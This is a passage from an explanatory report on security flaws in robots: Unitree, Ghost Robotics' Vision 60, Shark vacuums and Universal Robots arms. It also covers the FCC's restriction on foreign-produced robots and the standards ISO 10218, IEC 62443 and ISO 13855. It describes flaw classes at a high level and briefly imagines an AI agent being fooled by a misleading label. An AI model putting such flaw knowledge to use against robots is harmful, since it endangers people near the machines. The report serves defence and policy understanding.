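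Laflamme believes his Bluetooth attack could spread from robot to robot, as the 2025 attack could, but he tested this on only two G1s in one room. Nobody has confirmed that either flaw affects other Unitree models.

Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published his findings on August 27. The check blocked the attack as he had demonstrated it, but it did not stop anyone who had already obtained a robot's key or who had an account linked to the robot, as a former employee of its owner might. Stopping them requires a change to the robot itself. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), an article on a British news site, reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on September 1. Laflamme says it should block the attack, though he has not checked. He praised Unitree's security team for its quick response, whereas a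 year earlier the company had stopped answering its mail. His work earned him $6,700 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws.

### Weakly protected updates

A fix like firmware 1.5.5.0 depends on the robot's ability to recognize a genuine update. In February 2026, a group called Austin Hackers Anonymous reported that Unitree's robots could not do this reliably. According to the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalogue of software flaws, Unitree encrypts its updates, but attackers can obtain the key material that protects the encryption (NVD, 2026). An outsider could therefore alter an update, and the robot would still accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling on February 26.

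Encryption is the wrong way to verify a robot's updates when the robot holds the secret key. The robot needs that key to read an encrypted update, and with many kinds of encryption the same key can also produce a fake update that the robot would accept. A digital signature uses two keys. The manufacturer signs the update with a private key that never leaves the company, and the robot checks the signature with a public key. Someone who takes the robot apart finds only the public key, which cannot sign updates.

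Altered firmware could change how a robot balances, how fast it moves or when it stops for an obstacle, and restarting the robot would not remove it. In February, nobody had publicly documented a way to install altered firmware without the owner's knowledge, which reduced the practical risk. An attacker would have had to trick the owner into installing it or find another way in.

NVD does not list a version that fixes the flaw. Its written description covers all Unitree products, but its machine-readable list of affected products includes only versions of the Go1 and Go2 robot dogs. A company that automatically checks its equipment against such lists could miss the flaw in a Unitree humanoid.

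Some owners may not want the weakness fixed. Mayoral-Vilches had earlier found Unitree robots sending data to servers in China without notifying their owners, and he told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Accepting only software signed by the manufacturer protects a robot's owner against outsiders, but it also prevents the owner from removing anything the manufacturer put there, so the owner has to trust the manufacturer.

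### The Vision 60

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws that Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio found in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. The simplest was the lack of a login, which let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch through its cameras, adjust its sensors, steer it, and pause or stop it, including with the emergency stop. It may well be right to let anyone stop the robot, but the missing login also let a stranger make it walk. The Vision 60 weighs about 50 kilograms, so an unexpected movement could injure a technician leaning over its legs.

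Ghost Robotics in effect relied on the Wi-Fi network to keep strangers out. Zero trust was meant to replace this arrangement, because an intruder who gets onto the network, or a visitor who has its password, faces no further checks.

The robot also failed to control how many people could use it at once. An attacker with a modified copy of the app could join while the real operator was using it, watch the video and send some commands. The operator would stay connected and see no sign of the intruder. A hidden second session mostly threatens confidentiality in an office system, but on a walking robot it could mean that two people are giving instructions while only one of them is watching where the robot goes. The operator might also mistake an unexpected turn for a fault.

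The remaining flaw was that the robot and the app did not use cryptography to confirm that messages came from each other and had arrived unchanged. An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator, take control and keep the operator locked out while the robot was still moving. NIST's industrial overlay tries to avoid this kind of lockout.

INCIBE rates all three flaws as high severity and lists no known attacks that use them. Its July 27 advisory gave no solution, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found the wording unchanged on December 4. Ghost Robotics may have privately given customers a fix, but it has not announced one. Until it does, an operator can at least restrict who knows the Wi-Fi password and keep people out of the robot's reach.

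### Vacuums that could command each other

The Shark flaw was in the vacuums' permissions, rather than a missing login like the Vision 60's. Each connected vacuum had its own digital certificate that identified it to Shark's cloud service on Amazon Web Services (AWS). This is a sound method of authentication, and better than the shared key in Unitree's robots. But Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher known as tokay0 extracted the certificate from one vacuum and found that it could be used to send commands to others in the same AWS region, the group of data centers that serves one part of the world.

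The researcher tested the flaw on two vacuums he had bought, using the first to take remote control of the second. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also access the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. The flaw clearly violated the principle of least privilege, because one vacuum does not need to control another.

A small robot vacuum can't do much physical damage, though someone could trip over one that starts moving unexpectedly in the dark. The greater danger is to privacy, because an intruder who hijacks the vacuum can move its camera from room to room, which isn't possible with a fixed camera.

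The flaw may also have affected many homes. In 24 hours of watching one AWS region, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers, and about 674,000 of those machines sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He did not try to control them, so 674,000 is only a rough estimate of how many were vulnerable.

SharkNinja states that it has "completely addressed" the problem, and tokay0 records July 20, 2026, as the date of the fix. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. Wrong permissions in a cloud service that can command a whole fleet are dangerous, but the cloud service is also the quickest place to correct them. Because this fault was in the cloud service, SharkNinja could repair it for every vacuum at once, and owners did not have to install anything. Unitree could fix its ownership check the same way.

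### The same flaws in NIST's terms

NIST's catalogue has a control for each of these failures. The matches below are approximate, since a single flaw often breaks several controls.

| Flaw | Control that would have addressed it | Physical consequence | Fix by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree: shared setup keys | IA-5, management of passwords and keys | A stranger nearby can take over a robot dog or humanoid | Unitree announced fixes in 2025 |
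| Unitree: Bluetooth setup open to strangers | AC-18, wireless access | A stranger nearby can take over a humanoid | Firmware released; the researcher has not checked it |
| Unitree: no ownership check | AC-3, access enforcement | One customer can obtain the key to another's humanoid | Yes, in the cloud service |
| Unitree: weakly protected updates | SI-7, software integrity | Altered software can change how the robot moves | None listed |
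| Vision 60: no login | AC-14, actions allowed without a login | A stranger can steer the robot | None reported |
| Vision 60: hidden second session | AC-10, concurrent session control | Two people command one robot | None reported |
| Vision 60: unprotected messages | SC-23, session authenticity | The operator cannot regain control | None reported |
| Shark: permissions too broad | AC-6, least privilege | One vacuum's credential can drive another vacuum | Yes, in the cloud service |

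All of these controls can apply to robots as written. AC-14 suits robots unusually well because it requires an organization to decide which actions people may take without logging in. A manufacturer that had worked through it could have left the stop command open and required a password for steering. Seven of the eight controls are in NIST's moderate baseline. AC-10 is only in the high baseline, which is the appropriate one for a machine that could seriously injure someone.

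These cases support the view that existing rules, properly applied, would prevent a good deal of harm. They don't resolve the harder problem of an authorized command that hurts someone, because every case involved an intruder who should never have been able to give commands.

### A database of robot flaws

Examples from three manufacturers are too few to establish how common such flaws are. On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of published flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarizes the group's first analysis, which uses data up to November 16.

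| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, drones and AI software: an attacker can work over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robots only: an attacker on a network needs no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robots only: there is confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robots only: the flaw could have serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

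The 79.1% is easy to misread because it includes AI software, which has no body, and counts attackers within Bluetooth range together with those on another continent. Only eight of the 1,134 records describe attacks that require touching the hardware. The 229 records in neither group presumably involve attackers who already have some access to the device, such as an ordinary user account.

For robots, the 65.5% figure is more informative. It is the share of robot records in which a person on the right network could attack without having a password or tricking anyone. The Vision 60's missing login fits that description if the database counts the robot's own Wi-Fi as a network.

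Fixes have been confirmed for 49.8% of the robot flaws, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. Part of the gap may exist because much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a repair, whereas a robot manufacturer may send an update to its customers without announcing it. Some fixes are also hard to classify. Unitree has released firmware 1.5.5.0, for example, but the person who found the flaw has not tested it. Some of the robot flaws without a publicly confirmed fix may therefore have been fixed.

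The 31.8% figure depends most on judgment. The group stresses that the figure comes from its own analysis and does not represent proven attacks. Modern Robotics & A.I. does not report the criteria or how the group chose its records, except that they were public. The criteria matter because the same flaw can be harmless on one robot and dangerous on another. An attacker with root access might do no physical damage if the machine has separate, tamper-proof limits on speed and force, and a reviewer who reads only the description of the flaw may not know whether those limits exist.

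The percentages are also limited by which flaws get recorded, since a flaw enters a public database only if someone looks for it and reports it. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. An expensive machine that nobody outside the manufacturer has examined would have no recorded flaws. The database also doesn't account for how many robots are in use. If each identifier is one record, the Vision 60 contributes three, and a flaw in a million vacuums would count the same as a flaw in a laboratory prototype.

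The group built the database with help from VicOne, a company that sells robot security. According to CTFtime, a directory of hacking competitions, researchers from VicOne's LAB R7 organize the community's Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral". The counts may be accurate, but VicOne benefits when robots look insecure, which is another reason to want the criteria for the 31.8%.

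That judgment was worth attempting because the usual severity scores show little about physical danger. Most official records use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can exploit it remotely, needs no login, or can read, alter or disable a great deal. The Vision 60's missing login scores 8.7, as does the network flaw in the G1 EDU. An office printer with the same kind of flaw would also score 8.7, because the base score doesn't depend on a machine's weight or who is standing next to it. The current version of CVSS has optional safety metrics, but INCIBE didn't use them in its scores for the Vision 60.

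*Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, which announced an older collection, made much the same criticism of CVSS. It argued that the system fails to capture how robots interact with people and their surroundings, and proposed a robot-specific alternative that includes safety. If two robots each have a flaw scored 8.7, an owner with time to patch only one can't tell from the scores which flaw could hurt somebody.

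### The restriction on foreign-produced robots

On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-produced mobile robots from the US market by adding them to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security or to people's safety. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it.

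A group of agencies convened by the White House made the underlying judgment. FCC (2026) explains that the law allows the FCC to update the list only at the direction of national security authorities. The agencies gave two main reasons. Dependence on foreign robots could expose the US supply chain to disruption, and the robots' network connections could let hostile actors watch Americans, manipulate a robot's data and movements, or "remotely commandeer the robots".

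Paganini (2026), in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, notes that the FCC's decision is preventive. It is based on earlier security research, including work on Bluetooth attacks and exposed camera feeds, and cites no confirmed campaign against robots in use.

The restriction covers much more than humanoids. According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, an "advanced robotic device" is a mobile machine that meets all of these conditions:

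- It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from the person who commands or supervises it.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote commands.

Many robot vacuums meet these conditions, as do delivery robots and the wheeled robots that carry goods around warehouses. Under the definition, the software includes an AI model's learned weights, even if the model runs on a remote server. The definition excludes connected cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, certain medical and mobility devices, and fixed industrial robots. The warehouse arm from the previous section would therefore be exempt if it were bolted to the floor. Foreign-produced drones have been on the Covered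 List since December 2025 under a separate entry.

A robot counts as "foreign-produced", and so falls under the restriction, unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and domestic parts account for more than 65% of the cost of all its parts. The threshold rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029. For example, a robot assembled in Ohio with $10,000 worth of parts, $7,000 of them American, would pass if delivered through 2028 but fail if delivered later.

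The test comes from the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that parts from allied countries do not count as domestic. The restriction applies to an American company that designs its robot in the United States and builds it in Canada or Japan, but it may not apply to a foreign company that builds in the United States with enough American parts.

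### Conditional approval and existing robots

A manufacturer that fails the test can apply to the Department of War for Conditional Approval. The department grants it if it finds that the product does not pose an unacceptable risk. Applicants must disclose their owners, suppliers and parts, and the origin of the robot's design and onboard software. They must also submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. Sidley reports that manufacturers must apply by January 1, 2028, that the department's decisions are final, and that the department can withdraw an approval and bar the company from applying again.

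The restriction does not apply to models that the FCC has already authorized, so shops can still import and sell them, and owners can still use them. It also does not affect purchases by the federal government. Unless another rule prevents it, an agency may buy a new robot that shops could not sell to households.

Under the FCC's ordinary rules, a manufacturer may not modify equipment on the Covered List, and a software patch counts as a modification. Sidley concludes that without an exception, a robot authorized before July 28 could not have received even a minor security patch. The FCC issued an exception the same day. It allows software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers, including security patches, until at least January 1, 2029. If the FCC had authorized the G1 EDU before the cutoff, Unitree could send its September firmware to American owners under this exception.

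The exception does not cover hardware changes, although some good fixes require them, such as adding a chip that stores each robot's keys where an intruder can't read them. A manufacturer could go on selling the old design in the United States but would need Conditional Approval for a safer successor. If the FCC lets the exception lapse in 2029, people will own working robots that nobody may legally repair. Fenwick reads the exception as a recognition that robots already in use would be more vulnerable to attack without it.

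### Is country of production a good proxy for security?

The three manufacturers suggest that the country of production is a poor measure of security. Unitree is Chinese, and the restriction blocks its new models unless the Department of War approves them. But Ghost Robotics is based in Philadelphia, and its robot had the most basic flaw of the three and still has no public fix. The restriction would let the company sell a new model without any login if it built the model in the United States with enough American parts. SharkNinja is also American, and its mistake was in the permissions of a cloud service, which don't depend on where its products are made.

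Robots from allied countries have had similar problems. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* (2020) records fixed, widely known credentials on the control dashboard of mobile robots from MiR, a Danish company. An intruder could use them to control the robots remotely. The restriction treats Danish and Chinese robots alike, but it also would not distinguish a Danish robot with unique keys and signed updates from one without them.

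These four companies show that American production does not guarantee good access control. They can't show whether Chinese robots are worse on average, because the sample is small and includes only companies whose products researchers found flaws in. Finding out would require running the same tests on comparable robots from several countries, including expensive ones that researchers rarely get to take apart.

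A better argument for the restriction than the number of flaws is that a manufacturer doesn't need a flaw to take over its own robots. It controls the cloud service and signs the updates, so a harmful command or update from the manufacturer would pass every check described so far. If a government can compel a company within its borders to send one, stronger passwords and signatures would not protect the owner. In the FCC's collection of supportive statements, *What They Are Saying* (2026), Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, warns that connected robots can collect sensitive data, map facilities and perhaps be manipulated remotely. He wants the government to act before critical infrastructure depends on them.

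Some evidence supports the concern about data. According to IEEE Spectrum, the data Mayoral-Vilches found going to China could include sound, images and information about the robot's surroundings. *Insecure Humanoids*, from Alias Robotics, the company he founded, presents the robots as potential platforms for espionage. Alias Robotics sells robot security, so it gains from such findings, and undisclosed data transfers do not prove that a government asked for them. Still, owners cannot consent to data collection that the manufacturer does not disclose.

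This argument would support restricting companies that a hostile government can influence. But the FCC's restriction covers a robot built in Britain by an American company, and it may exempt one that a Chinese company designs and programs but assembles in the United States with enough American parts. Sidley contrasts the restriction with the Commerce Department's rule on connected cars, which depends on a link to China or Russia and phases in its prohibitions over several model years. The Department of War can ask about foreign software when a company applies for Conditional Approval, but a company whose robot passes the domestic test never has to apply.

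One could defend the broader version by arguing that a company can hide its ties to another country behind subsidiaries more easily than it can disguise the location of a factory. But the restriction is easier to justify as a measure against supply-chain dependence, the agencies' other concern, than as a measure against hacking. The cost test makes sense for that purpose because a robot with mostly American parts, whether or not it was secure, would be easier to keep in production if a war or an export ban cut off foreign parts.

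Some supporters of the restriction openly cite commercial reasons. Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs and humanoids, praised the FCC's decision as support for both the domestic robotics industry and national security. Evan Beard, chief executive of the American robot maker Standard Bots, said that foreign-subsidized robots would "not be allowed to unfairly dominate U.S. robotics as they did solar." Both companies compete with foreign robot makers, so they would have reason to welcome the restriction even if it did nothing for security. The security argument could still be right, and a country may reasonably want its own robot industry. Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute instead defended the policy as incremental, since it spares existing devices and leaves a route to approval.

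Critics of the restriction can draw much of their case from the legal analyses. Sidley describes Conditional Approval as industrial policy, because it ties market access to promises about jobs and investment. Those promises are not evidence that a robot checks who is commanding it. The restriction could also hinder security research. If cheap foreign robots become scarce in the United States, fewer American researchers will be able to buy and examine them, while the models already on sale will stay in homes and workplaces with whatever flaws they have.

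A direct test of security would check whether each robot has its own key, whether its cloud service verifies ownership, whether the robot rejects altered updates, and whether an operator can always regain control. The European Union comes closer to this by placing security duties on manufacturers regardless of where they build. The United States could add such tests to Conditional Approval and apply them to US-made robots too. The tests need not be expensive, given that tokay0 found the Shark flaw with two vacuums he had bought himself. They would not protect anyone from a manufacturer that misuses its own access, so the government would still need a way to decide which manufacturers to trust.

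## Industrial robot arms: ISO 10218 and IEC 62443

Factories had rules about who could move a robot long before robots connected to the cloud. The main ones are in ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The IEC 62443 series, which covers the security of industrial control systems, includes the general rule on essential functions that applies to the locked control panel in the warehouse example.

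### Access control before networks

Suppose a technician has to teach the warehouse arm a new shelf position. She stands within its reach, holding a teach pendant, a portable control panel on a cable. She needs to be sure that the arm will move slowly and only when she wants it to. ISO (2025), the third edition of ISO 10218-1, covers four measures that together give her this control.

The technician starts with the mode selector. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute, the standard covers an automatic mode and two manual modes, reduced-speed and high-speed. The selector should lock in each position, for example with a removable key, and each position should allow only one mode. An access code can replace the key. The technician chooses reduced speed, traditionally at most 250 millimeters per second, and puts the key in her pocket.

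The pendant has an enabling device, usually a three-position switch. The arm can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, as a frightened person might.

While she works, the single point of control prevents anyone else from starting the arm from the main panel or over the network. Emergency stop buttons elsewhere still work. Protection from unexpected start-up covers cases in which nobody is commanding the arm, such as when power returns after an outage. For longer repairs, maintenance workers also switch off the power and fit their own padlocks to the switch to keep the machine off. They call this lockout, which is different from an account lockout that stops a user from logging in.

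Each measure has a rough counterpart in computing.

| Machine safety | Nearest equivalent in computing | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mode selector | A role, such as user or administrator | Anyone with the key gets the role |
| Enabling device | A session that expires | Permission ends as soon as the hand lets go |
| Single point of control | A limit on concurrent sessions | Other people can't start the arm but can still stop it |
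| Protection from unexpected start-up | A new login after a restart | It also covers faults and power cuts, when nobody has made a request |

These measures depend on where people are and what they are holding, and hardly at all on their identity. This is appropriate because the person beside the arm is most at risk and should control it, whatever their job title. ISO also lists single point of control and the enabling function among the robot's safety functions, along with speed monitoring. Engineers therefore have to show that these functions keep working despite faults, which few software companies do for a limit on concurrent sessions.

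The Vision 60 robot dog let an intruder join the operator's session unseen. It had no equivalent of the single point of control in ISO 10218, a standard for industrial robot arms that its makers could have consulted.

The older measures depend on the weak assumption that anyone misusing the robot has to be in the building. A key kept by a technician is good protection if the mode selector physically switches a circuit. But if the mode is selected by entering a code on a touchscreen, someone who takes over the underlying software may be able to change it without the code.

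### The cybersecurity clause

The 2025 edition addresses this weakness in a new clause, 5.1.16, which makes cybersecurity part of the robot's design requirements. A companion clause, 7.5.11, requires the instruction handbook to cover cybersecurity. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years of work.

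According to ISO's foreword, the standard covers cybersecurity only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". A manufacturer therefore has to address a weakness that would let an attacker start the arm while someone is beside it, or raise its speed limit. The clause would not normally cover theft of a welding program or an attack that only halted production. This boundary is sensible for a safety standard, but a company could comply with the standard and still have poor security in other respects.

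The clause is also short, taking up less than a page, while the clause on modes runs over several. Manufacturers have to look elsewhere for detail. iTeh Standards' *IEC TS 63074:2023* describes a technical specification that identifies which aspects of IEC 62443 matter for a machine's safety-related controls. EN 50742, a European machinery standard, also uses IEC 62443.

### How IEC 62443 divides a plant

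The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish IEC 62443. *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from ISAGCA, an ISA alliance that promotes the standards, says the committee first considered using office security standards. The committee decided these were not enough for a plant but kept much of their material. IEC (2013), which sets the requirements for whole systems, names an earlier revision of NIST's control catalogue as a key input.

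The series groups its technical requirements under seven headings, called foundational requirements. The examples apply them to the warehouse arm.

| Foundational requirement | Example at the arm |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | The controller verifies the supervisor, the panel and the AI agent |
| Use control | The agent can call "pick" but cannot change the force limit |
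| System integrity | The controller rejects altered software and malformed commands |
| Data confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read the orders or watch the camera |
| Restricted data flow | The label printer cannot send messages to the motion controller |
| Timely response to events | The controller records a refused command and alerts someone |
| Resource availability | A flood of network traffic does not prevent a stop |

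ISAGCA notes that people sometimes call the first two together "access control". The committee separated them only to keep the number of requirements under each heading manageable.

Under IEC 62443, a plant's owner can protect some devices more strongly than others by dividing the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the communication channels between them. According to ISAGCA, the standard calls for separate zones for several kinds of equipment, including safety equipment, wireless devices and anything that connects only temporarily. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) explains that the strongest controls belong at the zone boundaries, where they can filter what passes between zones.

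The warehouse might use four zones: the office network, the AI agent's server, the motion controller with its panel, and the safety controller with its sensors. The conduit from the agent to the motion controller would carry only calls to the three functions the agent needs (look, pick and place). No conduit would let the agent change anything in the safety zone. If a misleading label fooled the agent, or an intruder took over its server, the damage would be limited to what those three functions could do.

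Drawing the zones is easier than deciding what each conduit should let through. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), a paper on turning threat assessments into network access rules, cites earlier research that found little guidance on conduits. It also notes that giving a zone a security level does not by itself select any rule. For the arm, someone still has to decide whether "place" may include a speed and what the maximum allowed speed is.

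### Security levels

A zone's security level describes how capable an attacker the zone should withstand. The owner sets a target level after assessing the risk, chooses products that can meet it, and then measures the level the finished installation achieves. The target, the products' capability and the achieved level can differ. For example, a controller capable of level 3 gives much less protection if the installer leaves its authentication switched off.

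ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024) counts the requirements at each security level for components, meaning individual devices and programs.

| Level | What it protects against | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | 50 |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills | 93 |
| 3 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems | 116 |
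| 4 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, extensive resources and high motivation | 122 |

The step from level 1 to level 2 is the largest, and it is especially important for AI. At level 1, a component has to authenticate people, although everyone in a role may share one account. It doesn't have to support authentication between programs and devices, or check what each program may do. A level 1 arm could require a password from the supervisor and still execute any well-formed command from any program on the network. An AI agent is a program, so level 1 does not guarantee that the arm can distinguish the agent from an impostor.

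ISASecure runs a certification program for these standards, so it benefits when buyers ask for more. But its argument for level 2 is sound, because none of the attackers in the previous section's cases was casual, and exploiting several of the flaws took only general skills.

Level 2 still leaves out some protections that a moving machine needs. The component requirements don't limit concurrent sessions until level 3, and even then the limit can be more than one. ISO 10218 treats a single point of control as a safety function regardless of how skilled an attacker might be. A robot manufacturer that relied on IEC 62443 alone and aimed for level 2 could repeat the mistake made with the Vision 60.

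The wording of the security levels may change in Europe. iTeh Standards' *Security for industrial automation and control systems* presents a draft amendment from March 2026 that adapts the component standard to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The draft describes each level as reducing a risk "at minimum", and no longer as protecting against a kind of attacker. The new wording is more modest and probably more accurate. The draft also adds a method for evaluating products, with acceptance criteria for each requirement, which would make it harder for a manufacturer to claim that a product meets a requirement without testing it.

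### Essential functions

Ordinary security software usually denies access by default. If a login server is offline, nobody can log in. If a certificate has expired, the connection fails, and if a firewall can't determine whether a message is legitimate, it drops the message. This is reasonable for an email account, because a few hours without email rarely harms anyone, while an intruder might do lasting damage.

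Refusing a command to a machine can cause an injury. IEC (2013) states that security measures should not have the potential to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures, and adds that "IT security measures, as often deployed, do have this potential."

IEC 62443 defines an essential function as one needed to maintain health, safety, the environment or the availability of the equipment. ISAGCA lists three: the safety function that brings a dangerous process to a safe state, the control function that runs the equipment, and the operator's ability to see and manipulate it. Security measures must not adversely affect these functions unless a risk assessment supports the exception.

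The standard applies the rule to several situations:

- Access control must not prevent an essential function from operating. An account that someone needs for one must not lock, even temporarily.
- Recording who did what must not significantly delay the system's response.
- If a firewall fails and cuts a zone off from the rest of the network, the essential functions inside the zone must continue.
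- An attack that floods the network must not prevent a safety function from acting.

In the warehouse, this means the supervisor must be able to use the panel to free someone pinned against the shelf, even after five wrong passwords, during a network failure, or when the login server is down, so the panel can't depend on a distant server to approve the movement. An intruder would take longer to abuse a local key or a panel in a staffed, locked room than an open network port, and either would still work in an emergency.

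From level 2, IEC 62443 still requires denying by default at zone boundaries, where a firewall blocks all traffic except what the owner has allowed. But the owner first has to work out what must keep working when the firewall blocks everything. From level 3, components must also support a manual override, which lets a supervisor exceed the usual permissions for a limited time. In a control room, this lets someone respond to an emergency that the person who set the permissions didn't foresee, though an office security team might regard it as a security weakness.

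An intruder can use any bypass meant for a rescuer, and a prankster can halt production all day if the stop command needs no password. For most robot arms, that risk is worth accepting, because a needless stop costs money, while a blocked stop could kill someone. The same argument does not justify a start command that needs no password. The rule is most useful when designers apply it to each command separately and do not exempt a whole panel or network port.

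Essential functions are harder to identify on a robot. The rule comes from plants where the process often has to keep running, because losing control of a chemical reactor can be worse than letting it continue. An arm that moves crates can usually stand still. IEC tells owners to identify which functions are "truly essential". For this arm, picking the next crate would not qualify, but stopping, holding a load, and moving slowly under a rescuer's control might.

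Deciding which functions are essential matters more when an AI agent helps control the arm. Because the agent performs part of the control function, a careless owner could classify all its commands as essential. Security staff would then have to avoid blocking the least predictable part of the system. It would be better to let them cut off the agent at any moment and have a small backup program lower the crate.

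### What a delay costs in distance

A security check can be harmful even if it always gives the right answer, because it takes time. The aim of positioning a safeguard, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, is for dangerous movement to end before any part of the body can reach it. A light curtain or laser scanner therefore has to be farther from the arm if the check delays the stop.

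Many engineers know the formula from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855:

S = K × T + C

S is the required distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time from detection to standstill, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them. The current edition, ISO (2024), changed the last term. Drives and Controls gives the new version:

S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

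D<sub>DS</sub> covers reaching past the safeguard, and Z covers any other allowances the installation needs, such as one for measurement error. S must be at least 100 millimeters. The part that matters for security, K × T, is the same in both editions.

Suppose a scanner protects the packing table beside the warehouse arm. The scanner, the controller and the brakes together take 0.5 seconds to stop the arm, and the two allowances add up to 0.9 meters. At a walking speed of 1.6 meters per second, the scanner has to detect people at least 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.7 meters from the danger. If the company routes the stop signal through a security gateway that takes 100 milliseconds to check it, T rises to 0.6 seconds and the distance increases by 16 centimeters to 1.86 meters.

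The delays below are illustrative.

| What the stop signal waits for | Added delay | Added distance |
|---|---|---|
| A cryptographic check on a fast controller | 1 millisecond | 1.6 millimeters |
| A reply from a server in the same building | 20 milliseconds | 3.2 centimeters |
| A reply from a distant cloud service | 100 milliseconds | 16 centimeters |
| A second attempt after a server fails to reply | 2 seconds | 3.2 meters |
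| A person typing a code from a phone | 15 seconds | 24 meters |

If the arm is also moving toward the person, its own travel during the delay adds to the distance.

A company can plan for 16 centimeters when it designs the floor. The danger is greater when someone adds the gateway years later, because network staff may not know that the scanner's position depends on their equipment. Everything would appear to work, but a person walking toward the arm could reach it before it stopped. The company should therefore measure the stopping time again after any security change that affects a stop signal.

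Safety signals can still be protected with cryptography, and the effect on the system can be small. *On Design-time Security in IEC 61499 Systems* (2021) added encryption to industrial control software in a case study of protective functions in an electricity grid. The encryption introduced a delay, but the system could still meet most of its time limits. Meeting most limits is not enough for a safety function, though, so engineers would have to check each one.

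They can also choose which signal to authenticate. A forged stop is a nuisance, but a forged message that nobody is near the arm could lead to an injury. The scanner can continuously send authenticated "area clear" messages, and the arm can stop whenever a valid one doesn't arrive on time, so denying by default makes the arm safer. Verifying each message still adds to T, but it could take only about a millisecond.

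### The Universal Robots flaw

In May 2026, Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer of robot arms that often work beside people, disclosed a serious flaw in PolyScope 5, its controller software. The flaw was in the Dashboard Server, which lets other equipment on a network load, start and stop the arm's programs. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) explains that the server passed text it received to the operating system without removing characters that have a special meaning there. An attacker could, without logging in, hide an operating-system command in an ordinary-looking message, and the controller would run it.

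The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An attacker could exploit it only if the owner had enabled the Dashboard Server and the attacker could reach that server over the network, usually from inside the same company. Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty found the flaw, and version 5.25.1 fixes it. The US agency CISA knew of no attacks that had used the flaw but judged that attackers could automate the exploit (GCVE, 2026).

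Several requirements in IEC 62443 bear on it.

| Component requirement | Lowest level | Effect on this flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 1 | The server rejects the hidden command |
| Least functionality | 1 | The server stays off where nobody uses it |
| Network segmentation | 1 | Fewer devices can reach the server |
| Authentication and authorization of programs and devices | 2 | An attacker needs a valid identity first |

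Input validation is the best answer because it would have removed the flaw. The text here was malformed in a way programmers have known about for decades, unlike the target in the warehouse example, which was dangerous but valid. The company advises owners who can't update immediately to put the robot behind a firewall, restrict which computers can connect, and turn the Dashboard Server off if no application needs it. These measures correspond to the next two rows.

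Even when a standard requires input validation, testing is needed to find the places where a programmer forgot it. A separate part of IEC 62443 covers how manufacturers should develop and test their products. Experience in machine safety is not a substitute for this work. Universal Robots had access to expertise in robot safety, since its technical compliance officer, Roberta Nelson Shea, also leads the ISO working group responsible for ISO 10218.

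For someone standing next to the arm, the most important question is whether an attacker could have disabled its safety functions. Universal Robots' arms have a separate safety controller that limits speed and force and handles the emergency stop. The advisory does not mention this safety controller. It warns of "compromise of the controller", which probably means the main computer that runs PolyScope. CISA rates the technical impact as "total", but that rating describes control over the affected software and does not establish whether the speed and force limits would have held.

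If an attacker could not reach the safety controller, they could have started the arm unexpectedly but not exceeded its limits. An unexpected start would be much less dangerous with a soft gripper than with a blade. If the main computer could alter the safety settings, the limits would have offered little protection.

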